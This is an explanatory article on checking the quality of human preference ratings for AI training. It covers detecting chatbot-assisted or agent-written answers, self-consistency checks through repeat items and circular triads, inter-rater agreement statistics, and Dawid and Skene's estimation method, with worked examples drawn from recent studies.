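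Zhang, Walatka and colleagues provide a more independent estimate. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that detected commercial agents and rarely flagged people. At least one of the five flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. If the tests detect every agent, the estimated share of agents on Prolific, corrected for false positives, is (6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or 3.7%. With only 200 Prolific respondents, the difference from the in-person group is not statistically significant, and some of those flagged may have been people who pasted in text.

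Both sides accept that an AI agent can complete a survey, but they disagree about whether agents do so in appreciable numbers and whether a detector that outsiders cannot inspect can settle the question. The evidence so far favours the critics, who doubt that agents are common, on Prolific and similar platforms, but not on Mechanical Turk. That may change. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that falling costs make today's low rates a poor guide to future risk.

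Cost may also be a weaker deterrent in annotation work than in surveys. In Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' study, one agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, evaded every test it attempted, but running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1. The survey took 22.5 minutes, so the agent cost about $17 an hour, less than the $28 or more an hour that the vendor for Community Alignment paid its annotators.

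### Why rare AI ratings still matter

If AI writes 1% of the ratings, the overall average barely changes. Suppose 60% of people choose the correct answer, A, and a chatbot always chooses the flattering answer, B. If the chatbot gives one rating in a hundred, A's share falls by 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6 percentage points.

Ratings from chatbots are unlikely to be spread evenly. If a team has ten raters for Danish and one of them uses a chatbot for every rating, the chatbot supplies 10% of the Danish ratings, and A's share falls by 6 points. Raters who use the same chatbot will tend to share its errors, which do not cancel out.

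Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found such a shift when they asked survey respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, removing the flagged respondents lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person group's average. Such shifts can go in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI help weakened an experimental effect and another in which it inflated a result.

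When raters submit a chatbot's answers as their own, training pushes the rated model towards the chatbot's choices as well as people's. Lin warns in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) that contaminated answers can end up in future models' training data. If the chatbot is an earlier version of the rated model, the developer is training the model on its own opinions and recording them as human. A developer who wants a chatbot's opinions can collect them more cheaply, and label them correctly, by asking the chatbot directly.

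### Identity and work history

Identity checks make it harder for one person to run many accounts. Verasight, a survey company, says it requires a verified phone number from a major American carrier, details that match public records, a steady location and consistent answers from one survey to the next. Even if these checks correctly identify an account's owner, they don't show who chose between A and B. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) note in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that Prolific advertises its participants as "ID-checked". All 7,100 assisted submissions came from Prolific accounts.

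Because a few workers account for most of the AI help, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining signs of it across all the studies a worker has done. Suppose that each of the 1,000 raters gives 500 ratings, that 1% of all the ratings are AI-assisted, and that these are as concentrated among a few raters as they are on Prolific. Suppose also that a check flags half of the assisted ratings and 2% of the unassisted ones.

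| Raters | Assisted ratings per rater | Expected flags per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 50 heavy users of AI | 64 | 41 |
| 950 others | 2 | 11 |

The check flags about 12,400 ratings, and 9,900 of those are honest, so deleting every flagged rating would mostly delete good data. Counting flags per rater works much better. If the flags are independent, a limit of 25 per rater separates honest raters from the rest almost completely. In practice, honest raters have different habits, and someone who drafts explanations in another program will set off a pasting check every time. The team should therefore look at a rater's work before removing them.

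### Checking ratings as well as free text

Most tools check written answers for AI use. Prolific says its check works only on free-text questions and has 98.7% precision, meaning that 98.7% of the answers it flags involved AI. It would miss the half of assisted submissions that involved assisted choices and ratings, unless the same submission also contained assisted text.

The precision figure also depends on how common AI use was in Prolific's test. If half of the test answers used AI, a flag multiplies the odds that an answer used AI by about 76. Where only 1% of answers use AI, the same flag would be right about 43% of the time. Precision doesn't measure how many AI answers the check misses.

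The team can record whether raters copy the two answers or leave the page before voting. Xu and Malkin found copying and pasting a relatively reliable sign of AI use, and they told participants in advance what they would record. Blocking these actions is less attractive because it lowered data quality on Mechanical Turk, although it also reduced AI use. Asking people not to use AI takes little effort. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked showed signs of using it, but Rilla, Werner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which up to 24% of workers ignored such a request.

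The ratings themselves can also help reveal that a rater copied an AI's answers, but checking agreement between raters is not enough. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers matched those of human raters more closely than two experts' preferences matched each other. A rater who copies GPT-4 can therefore score unusually well on agreement. They propose that the team collect its own AI ratings and then check what information each rater's ratings add.

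Suppose the team's chatbot chose A on 100 pairs. Careful raters each choose A on 70 of these, and any two of them agree on 66. Their answers on different pairs match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The score is the agreement on the same pairs minus the agreement on different pairs, so careful raters score 66 − 58 = 8 points. A rater who copies the chatbot always chooses A and agrees with a careful rater on 70 pairs, more than the 66 between careful raters. But the copier's answers also match a careful rater's 70% of the time on different pairs, so the copier scores 70 − 70 = 0.

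Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested a version of this score on 10,461 comparisons after replacing some of the real raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. The score ranked a real rater above a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 68% for a standard method that estimates reliability from the pattern of agreement alone. The method works best when the team uses the same chatbot as the rater, but the team usually cannot know which one that is. Some real raters also scored below the average cheat, so a low score is a reason to check someone's work more closely, not proof that they used AI.

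Any of these checks needs a baseline from people known to be working unaided. Some of the 12 tests that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried flagged more than 16% of the people who took the survey in person. Without that group, the researchers might have mistaken those failures for signs of AI. A team could have some of its raters work under supervision for a day and see how often its checks flag them. It should also change the checks from time to time, since the agent that escaped detection had advance information about what to expect.

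## Checking that raters agree with themselves

Teams can test whether a rater has a stable opinion, which attention checks and AI detection do not measure. They can show the rater the same pair of answers twice and see whether the choice changes, or have the rater compare three or more answers to one prompt and see whether the choices fit a single ranking. Neither test needs a known right answer, so both work for matters of taste.

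### Showing the same item twice

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5% to 8% of each rater's items be repeats, drawn at random and covering each type of content. At least 20 other items should come between the two showings so that the rater doesn't answer from memory, and a separate session is better still. Each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeats. In the programme with 1,000 raters, someone who judges 500 pairs would see 25 to 40 repeats, but someone who judges 100 would see only 5 to 8, which is too few. On a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, 5% repeats would add a modest $250 to the $5,000 bill.

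The team should also swap the positions of the two answers in half of the repeats. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer then agrees with themselves only 50% of the time, the same as a rater who picks at random. For other raters, the difference in self-agreement between swapped and unswapped repeats measures how much position sways them.

Whether two ratings count as the same depends on the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest these limits:

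| Scale | Consistent | Marginal | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | up to 15 points apart | 16 to 30 apart | more than 30 apart |
| 1 to 5 | up to 1 point apart | 2 apart | 3 or more apart |
| A or B | same choice | (none) | different choice |

These limits are looser than they look, since someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale lands within one point of their earlier rating 52% of the time and three or more points away only 24% of the time. On the 100-point scale, random ratings fall within 15 points of each other 28% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues offer the limits for teams that cannot set their own. Teams that can set their own should collect repeated ratings of clear cases, such as answers that are plainly wrong or off topic, and put the limit 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference between the repeated ratings.

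### How much 20 repeats reveal about one rater

If a rater sees n items a second time and gives the same answer on a share p of them, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 80% agreement on 20 repeated items, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the rater's long-run agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 98%.

Suppose 900 careful raters agree with themselves 80% of the time, 100 careless raters choose at random between two options, and the team flags anyone who repeats fewer than 14 of 20 choices. The team would flag 94 of the careless raters and 78 of the careful ones. With 100 repeats per rater and a cutoff of 65, it would misjudge almost nobody. The average self-agreement rate across the whole programme is far more precise than any one rater's. With 1,000 raters and 20 repeats each, its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points if the results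 are independent.

Repeat items still compare well with the usual alternative, in which an expert reviews a sample of each rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many judgements even an ideal reviewer would have to inspect to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, the reviewer would need 100 to 500 judgements per rater, because opinion on most pairs was close to evenly divided, which made random choices hard to distinguish from honest ones. They point out that a company that could afford so much expert time could hire the experts to do the rating.

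Their formula for repeat items also shows what the check cannot separate:

agreement = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

η is again the rater's attentiveness, the share of items they treat carefully, and δ measures how unsettled their careful choices are, from 0 for a firm view to 1 for a guess. An agreement rate of 80% fits a rater with firm views who treats 60% of the items carefully, but it fits equally well a rater who is always careful and has to guess on 40% of them. The team therefore also needs the attention checks, since a low score on repeats could result from either a lack of effort or the lack of a stable opinion.

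### How often people change their answers

Raters who are trying still contradict themselves quite often. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few bad workers don't explain the average. Earlier annotators had disagreed on the chosen texts, and easier texts would presumably give higher figures. Two studies the researchers reviewed found that self-agreement falls as the gap between showings grows, yet most of the research they found repeated items within a single session. Their search of more than 80,000 publications in the main archive for computational linguistics found only 56 that reported self-agreement.

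When raters change an answer, the new one may be better. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence, including some of the same material before and after the main round of work. Their agreement with themselves averaged 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with 0.51 for those with expertise and 0.39 for the others. The paper describes this agreement as low, but adds that perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any improvement in skill.

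The direction of a rater's label changes helps distinguish wavering from a shift in standards. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which contrasting phrases in research papers were annoying, and each labelled 80 phrases again as hidden repeats. The first annotator gave the same label 61 times and the second 67 times. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, a near balance that one would expect from wavering. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days but stayed flat within each batch, so repeats within a single session could not have revealed the change.

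### Counting circular triads

The usual way of counting circular triads (loops such as A over B, B over C and C over A) goes back to Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith in 1940, and Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, set it out in modern form. One rater compares every pair among n answers to the same prompt. If s is the number of comparisons that an answer wins, the number of circular triads is:

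T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

The first term is the number of ways to pick three answers. In any set of three that is not circular, exactly one answer beats the other two. The second term counts these non-circular sets by adding up, for each answer, the number of pairs of other answers that it beats. Subtracting the second term from the first gives the number of circular sets.

Kendall and Babington Smith then compare T with the largest number of loops possible, which is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even:

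ζ = 1 − T/T(max)

A rater whose choices all fit a single ranking scores 1. Five answers give ten comparisons, ten sets of three and at most five loops. The table takes a rater who prefers A to B to C to D to E and reverses one of that rater's choices.

| Reversed choice | Wins for A, B, C, D, E | Circular triads | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C over B | 4, 2, 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
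| D over B | 4, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| E over A | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.4 |

A single mistake can leave the score unchanged or lower it by more than half. If the rater swaps two adjacent answers in the ranking, the result is a different order with no loops. Choosing the worst answer over the best creates three loops. The count therefore catches gross errors but misses errors between the closest answers, which a repeat item might expose.

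The coefficient is also easy to misread. If a rater chooses at random in every comparison, each set of three answers has a 25% chance of being circular, and the average ζ is 0.75 with three answers, 0.5 with five and 0.14 with twenty. A ζ of 0.5 with five answers may look like moderate consistency, but it is the average for random choice. The share of sets that are circular is easier to interpret, because under random choice it averages 25% however many answers are compared.

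*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) recommends checking whether a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, because this avoids the delay and expense of asking people the same questions again. The paper considers the check unsuitable when raters must choose a winner, since random answers about three items are then consistent 75% of the time. If raters may also answer "about the same", only 13 of the 27 possible answer patterns (48%) are consistent, so passing is stronger evidence that a rater is consistent.

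A typical programme shows two answers per prompt, so it produces no triads. The team would need the same person to compare at least three answers in pairs, because ranking them all at once cannot produce a loop. The rater does not have to compare every pair. Pokharel and colleagues show that the team can use whichever sets of three have all their pairs compared, though if it collects half of the pairs at random, only one set in eight will be complete.

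### How the two checks are related

A simple model connects the two checks. Assume that a rater has a true order of preference but reverses each choice with probability e, independently every time. On a repeat item, the two answers differ when the rater makes exactly one reversal, either the first time or the second:

P(repeat disagrees) = 2e(1 − e)

Now take three answers with the true order A, B, C. A loop can arise in two ways. The rater may get A over B and B over C right but reverse A and C, which has probability e(1 − e)². Or the rater may reverse both A and B and B and C but get A over C right, which has probability e²(1 − e). Adding these gives:

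P(triad is circular) = e(1 − e)

So the share of circular triads should be half the rate at which repeats disagree.

| Chance of reversing a choice | Repeats that disagree | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 20% | 32% | 16% |
| 50% (random) | 50% | 25% |

Repeats are more informative than triads for checking a single rater. Disagreement on repeats differs by 18 percentage points between a rater who reverses 20% of choices and one who clicks at random, while the share of circular triads differs by only 9. A repeat also takes one extra judgement, while a triad takes three. Triads make sense when the programme already collects several answers per prompt and they require no extra judgements.

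*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides figures for real preference data. Participants compared two chatbot answers to their own questions, one written with stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. Setting 2e(1 − e) equal to the remaining 32% gives an e of 20%, which predicts that about 16% of triads would be circular. That prediction is untested because participants compared only two answers to each question.

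The 20% is also a rough figure. Sampling error would allow a range of 12% to 31% if the 75 results were independent, but they came from only ten people, so the uncertainty is greater. The scale also had an "about the same" option, and the study would have counted a switch to it on the second showing as a failure to pick the same answer, even though the participant had not reversed their preference.

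Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with limits set elsewhere. The earlier rule of 14 out of 20 flagged 9% of raters who agree with themselves 80% of the time, but it would flag 47% of those who do so 68% of the time.

The error rate also helps to judge a reward model. In the memory study, the reward model predicted 72.8% of choices on pairs for which participants had expressed a strong preference, which the study describes as close to the 73.9% self-agreement on such pairs. But self-agreement is lowered by noise in two choices, while a prediction is compared with only one. Self-agreement of 73.9% implies that people reverse about 15% of these choices, so a model that always predicted their true preferences would be right about 85% of the time. The reward model therefore had more room to improve than the study's comparison suggests.

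### Why close pairs break the assumption

The model assumes every choice is equally error-prone, which is almost certainly wrong. In the memory study, participants who had first called an answer "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%). When they had called it "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 (59%), not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The corresponding error rates are 15% and 29%. The samples are small, so the difference could be due to chance, but more errors are to be expected when two answers are close. *ELSPR* (2025), which studied loops in the choices of AI judges, compares close answers to neighbouring shades between yellow and orange, which neither people nor models can reliably tell apart.

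The Bradley-Terry formula gives the effect on the predicted link. If A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 1 point more than C, the rater reverses each close pair (A and B, B and C) 27% of the time and the wide pair (A and C) 12% of the time. Averaged over the three pairs, repeat ratings of the same pair disagree 33% of the time. The share of circular triads is 13%, which is less than half the disagreement rate (17%), because a loop requires either a mistake on the wide pair, which is rare, or mistakes on both close pairs.

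Repeat items can also make careful raters look careless on close pairs. When hardly anybody sees a difference between A and B, opinion may divide evenly, and each rater's own choice will waver. Liu and colleagues argue that the check works regardless of how evenly opinion divides. This is right when half of the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, since each rater will then repeat their choice.

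The two checks can also give different results for other reasons. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge who picks a new order at random each day and applies it strictly, which produces no loops within a day but fails repeats from one day to the next. A judge who always makes the same circular choices produces loops but passes the repeats. The researchers found a milder version of this split when three AI models decided which people should get housing or emergency care first. Llama had the fewest loops, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. When a rater's loop rate is much higher than half their rate of disagreement on repeats, the cause is probably something more stable than random slips.

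### Do inconsistent raters lack a preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from inconsistency. They argue that many ratings reflect either no preference at all, which is called a non-attitude, or a preference constructed on the spot. Philip Converse introduced the idea of non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Research on constructed preferences has found that people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, even though they mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100.

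They first used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator's rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

Similar items are not always identical, however, so both overall rates include some reasonable differences in ratings. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other cases, the person may have liked one answer more. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check with the same similarity cutoff, 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent. This larger set probably includes many different answers to the same prompt.

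The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to score four of the pairs differently. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details the school keeps. The average scores were 28 and 51, a sensible difference that still counts towards the 36%. In a second analysis that allows for such differences, 78 cases (12%) were strongly inconsistent. Of these, 47 come from the 281 comparisons between prompts that one of the researchers had judged equivalent, and in each the scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most striking case, one person scored two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

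The best evidence is a set of 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person scored the same answer by the same model to the same prompt, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues read the cases and sorted them as follows:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | a polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
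| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | a reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 |

The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to these 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores differed. They acknowledge that the sample cannot show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Because three ratings of one greeting make three pairs, a single person may also account for several cases.

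The labels also rest on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues report that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes, but they classified them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content, so the result follows largely from their method. The person who rated "Hello" might have been bored, which would make it a case of no effort. Or they may have been sure that the reply was fine but unsure what number to give it. In that case, they might have made the same choice each time if asked to pick between this reply and a rude one.

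Rewording a question without changing its meaning is a more direct test for constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest preparing reworded questions for 10% to 15% of items. For example, "Is this response helpful?" could become "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" would be invalid because it adds a criterion. If ratings change with the wording, the team has evidence about the cause that it couldn't get by repeating the original question.

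### The link between inconsistency and harsher ratings

The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators changes which prompts are judged harmful. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. According to the main text, filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. If this is right, inconsistency makes the data more permissive, and averaging the ratings does not remove the effect.

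No PluriHarms annotator rated the same prompt twice, so "inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A theme contains both mild and serious prompts, so the measure can penalise people who distinguish carefully between them, because their ratings will vary more than those of someone who rates the whole theme at 90.

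The scale's upper limit may also explain part of the link between harshness and consistency. Suppose one person rates three prompts in a theme at 60, 75 and 90. Another sees the same differences between the prompts but is 35 points harsher. Their ratings would be 95, 110 and 125, but the scale stops at 100, so they enter 95, 100 and 100. The standard deviation falls from 15 points to 3, which makes the harsher person look far more consistent. Dividing by each person's own variation only partly corrects this, because the random sets include mild prompts that the harsher person rates well below 100.

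The 18.6% figure is also easy to misread. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. An appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the published figure seems to combine the two counts, which together come to 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent half would change about 11% of verdicts. The study has no independent measure of harm, so some of those changes may be for the worse. The researchers also leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model.

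The paper establishes that ordinary raters sometimes give the same answer very different scores when they rate it more than once. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of this inconsistency, so a team cannot screen for it at recruitment and has to measure it during the work.

### When a loop is reasonable

A rater can produce a circular triad without making a mistake. Imagine three answers to a medical question. A is the most accurate, then B, then C. B is the shortest, then C, then A. C has the kindest tone, then A, then B. A rater who prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The rater will make the same choices every time, and will therefore pass every repeat item but fail every triad. Amidei accepts that a loop caused by a vague criterion, such as overall quality, is not strictly a failure of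 consistency. A loop is better evidence of carelessness when the question is narrow, such as which answer is more grammatical.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people really have circular preferences. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky offered gambles that ranged in small steps from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Some participants ignored the slight difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize. But they chose the safer gamble when they compared the two ends of the range, where the odds differed too much to ignore, so their choices systematically formed a loop.

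Michel Regenwetter and colleagues replied in 2011 that data of this kind do not prove that anyone's preferences are circular. Suppose a person's order of preference is A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. The person is perfectly consistent on each occasion, yet over time chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. They reanalysed Tversky's results and many later ones and found that much of the evidence fits shifting preferences of this sort. The two accounts do make different predictions. If a person's preferences merely shift between consistent orders, then:

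P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The shifting person scores exactly 1 (⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓), while the rater of medical answers scores 2. To estimate these probabilities, a team would have to show the same rater the same three pairs many times, which is too much work for routine quality control. The dispute matters less for training than in psychology, because a reward model cannot represent the loop whichever side is right.

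### The rater who always picks the longer answer

A rater who always chooses the longer answer gets a perfect score on both checks without reading either answer, and so can outscore careful raters. The same answer is longer each time an item is repeated, even if the team swaps the sides, so the rater agrees with themselves 100% of the time. Lengths also form an order, so there are no circular triads and ζ is 1. Pokharel and colleagues say that their measures cannot detect a judge who is biased in a perfectly consistent way.

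Milder versions of this rule are probably common. In the memory study, the two strongest predictors of a person's choice were which answer had more headings and which was longer. Some of the chosen answers may have been better, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. Repeats and triads can't show whether a rater chose an answer for its quality or for its headings and length.

Perfect consistency can also be a warning sign. If careful raters repeat 68% of their choices on close pairs, only about one in 2,200 would repeat all their choices on 20 such pairs. A rater who does may have unusually firm views, but may also be following a simple rule or copying from a chatbot that always gives the same verdict. The team can quickly check by counting how often the rater chose the longer answer, the one with more headings or the one that agrees with the user.

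## Checking that raters agree with each other

A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeat item but will often disagree with people who read both answers. Comparing raters can also expose someone who has consistently misread the instructions. To make these comparisons, the team needs overlap items, which several raters judge independently, and a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance.

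### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the raw agreement. C is the agreement the two raters would reach if each kept their own mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. For a yes/no question, C is the product of the two raters' shares of "yes" plus the product of their shares of "no". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table compares two pairs of raters who each judge 100 items.

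| How often each rater says "yes" | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Different answers | Raw agreement | C | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

In the second row, each rater says "no" to ten items, but only five of those items are the same. The raters agree well on the common answer but poorly on the rare one. Something similar happened in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), in which people labelled social media content about American elections. They agreed on 92% of judgements about satire, but kappa was only 0.16. Together, these figures suggest that they used the satire label about 5% of the time. For sensationalism, raw agreement was much lower (68%) but kappa was higher (0.23).

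In pairwise comparison, kappa also depends on how the team records the choices. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of pairs, and each prefers a new model to an old one 90% of the time. If the team records the winner as "new" or "old", kappa is 0.44. If it shuffles the sides and records "left" or "right", each side wins about half the time and kappa is 0.80, even though the raters' choices are the same. With evenly split answers, kappa is 2P − 1, where P is the proportion of pairs on which the raters agree.

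Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if each item has a different set of them:

α = 1 − D(observed) / D(expected)

The observed disagreement is the share of an item's other ratings that differ from a given rating, averaged over all ratings. The expected disagreement is the chance that two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset differ. In the second row of the table, the 200 ratings include 180 "yes" and 20 "no", so the expected disagreement is 18.1% and alpha is 1 − 10/18.1, or 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

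On ordered scales, both statistics can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the ratings, so on a five-point scale a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

| Data | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two raters, same items, unordered answers | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters, same items, ordered scale | Quadratic weighted kappa |
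| Three or more ratings on every item, always the same number, unordered answers | Fleiss' kappa, an extension to several raters |
| Varying numbers of ratings, missing answers, any scale | Krippendorff's alpha |

*HelpSteer2* (2024), a preference dataset with about 1,000 annotators, measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa rather than Krippendorff's alpha because the same annotators rarely rated the same set of items. Alpha can also handle that situation, and would be the more natural choice for a programme with 1,000 raters.

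### Agreement rates in preference data

Agreement on preferences is often only moderate. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on professional work, experts compared work products from their own occupation. Annotators compared answers by six AI models in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and dialogues about dementia care in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026). *TaP* (2025) compared AI models' preference labels with people's own choices.

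| Study | Raw agreement between people | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56% | α = 0.12 |
| *GDPval* | 71% | about 0.42, from 2P − 1 |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | not given | α = 0.47 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | not given | α = 0.59 |
| *TaP* | nearly 80% | about 0.60, from 2P − 1 |

Inattention probably doesn't explain most of this disagreement. The people judging persuasiveness had passed both attention checks, and the experts in *GDPval* spent over an hour on each comparison on average. The answer options also matter. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of disagreements involved one rater calling a tie and the other picking a side. When both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68.

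Some published figures are much higher because the researchers removed much of the disagreement before measuring agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for over 40,000 comparisons. The researchers collected three to five annotations per comparison, kept the three that were closest together, and dropped the comparison if even those were more than two points apart. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for each stage for an earlier dataset processed in the same way. Kappa was 0.489 in the raw data, 0.843 after these two steps, and 0.878 once the researchers also dropped comparisons whose average was close to a tie.

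Keeping only the closest three of five ratings can produce perfect agreement even when the ratings contain no information. If five raters each choose between A and B by tossing a coin, at least three of them will always match. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale that these datasets used, but a team should still calculate agreement before filtering any ratings.

### Dawid and Skene's method

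Majority voting gives every rater equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way of estimating each rater's error rates and the likely true answers together. A team that knew the true answers could easily calculate the error rates, and a team that knew the error rates could work out the most likely answers. Their method starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

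1. Take the majority answer on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses, separately for each true answer. A rater might recognise 95% of the items where A is right but only 70% of those where B is right.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer on every item, using the error rates from step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each possible answer in proportion to its probability, until the figures stop changing.

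Step 3 scores each answer by multiplying how common it is overall by the probability that each rater would have voted as they did if that answer were true. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time votes for A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time vote for B. If A and B are equally common, that factor is the same for both and can be left out. The score for A is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of A is therefore 0.144/0.180, or 80%, even though the majority chose B.

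The method assumes that every item has one true answer, that a rater is equally likely to err on easy and hard items of the same kind, and that raters make their mistakes independently. If one of the two weaker raters had copied the other, their two votes should count as one, and the probability of A should be 86%. The method does not account for the copying and would still give 80%. Six copies of the same wrong vote would outweigh the accurate rater's vote.

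Using Dawid and Skene's probabilities instead of the majority vote doesn't always change a study's conclusions. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, compared classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on AI labels, and scored them both ways. For each of the four base models, the same type of classifier scored higher under both methods.

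### Screening raters by agreement

To screen raters, the team chooses items for several people to rate, measures how often each rater agrees with the others, and inspects the outliers before deciding what to do about them. Whether this works depends largely on which items the team chooses. On an item where 60% of careful raters prefer A over B, two careful raters agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while someone who clicks at random agrees with a careful rater 50% of the time.

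The table shows how many overlap items are needed to tell a careful rater from a random one. The cutoff is halfway between their expected scores and at least two standard errors from each.

| Share of careful raters who prefer the more popular answer | Items needed when comparing with one careful rater | Items needed when comparing with the majority of a large group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10,000 | 400 |
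| 75% | 256 | 64 |
| 90% | 39 | 25 |

Comparing each rater with a group is therefore much more efficient, and so is choosing pairs on which most people agree. However, pairs on which almost everyone agrees have the same weakness here as in attention checks.

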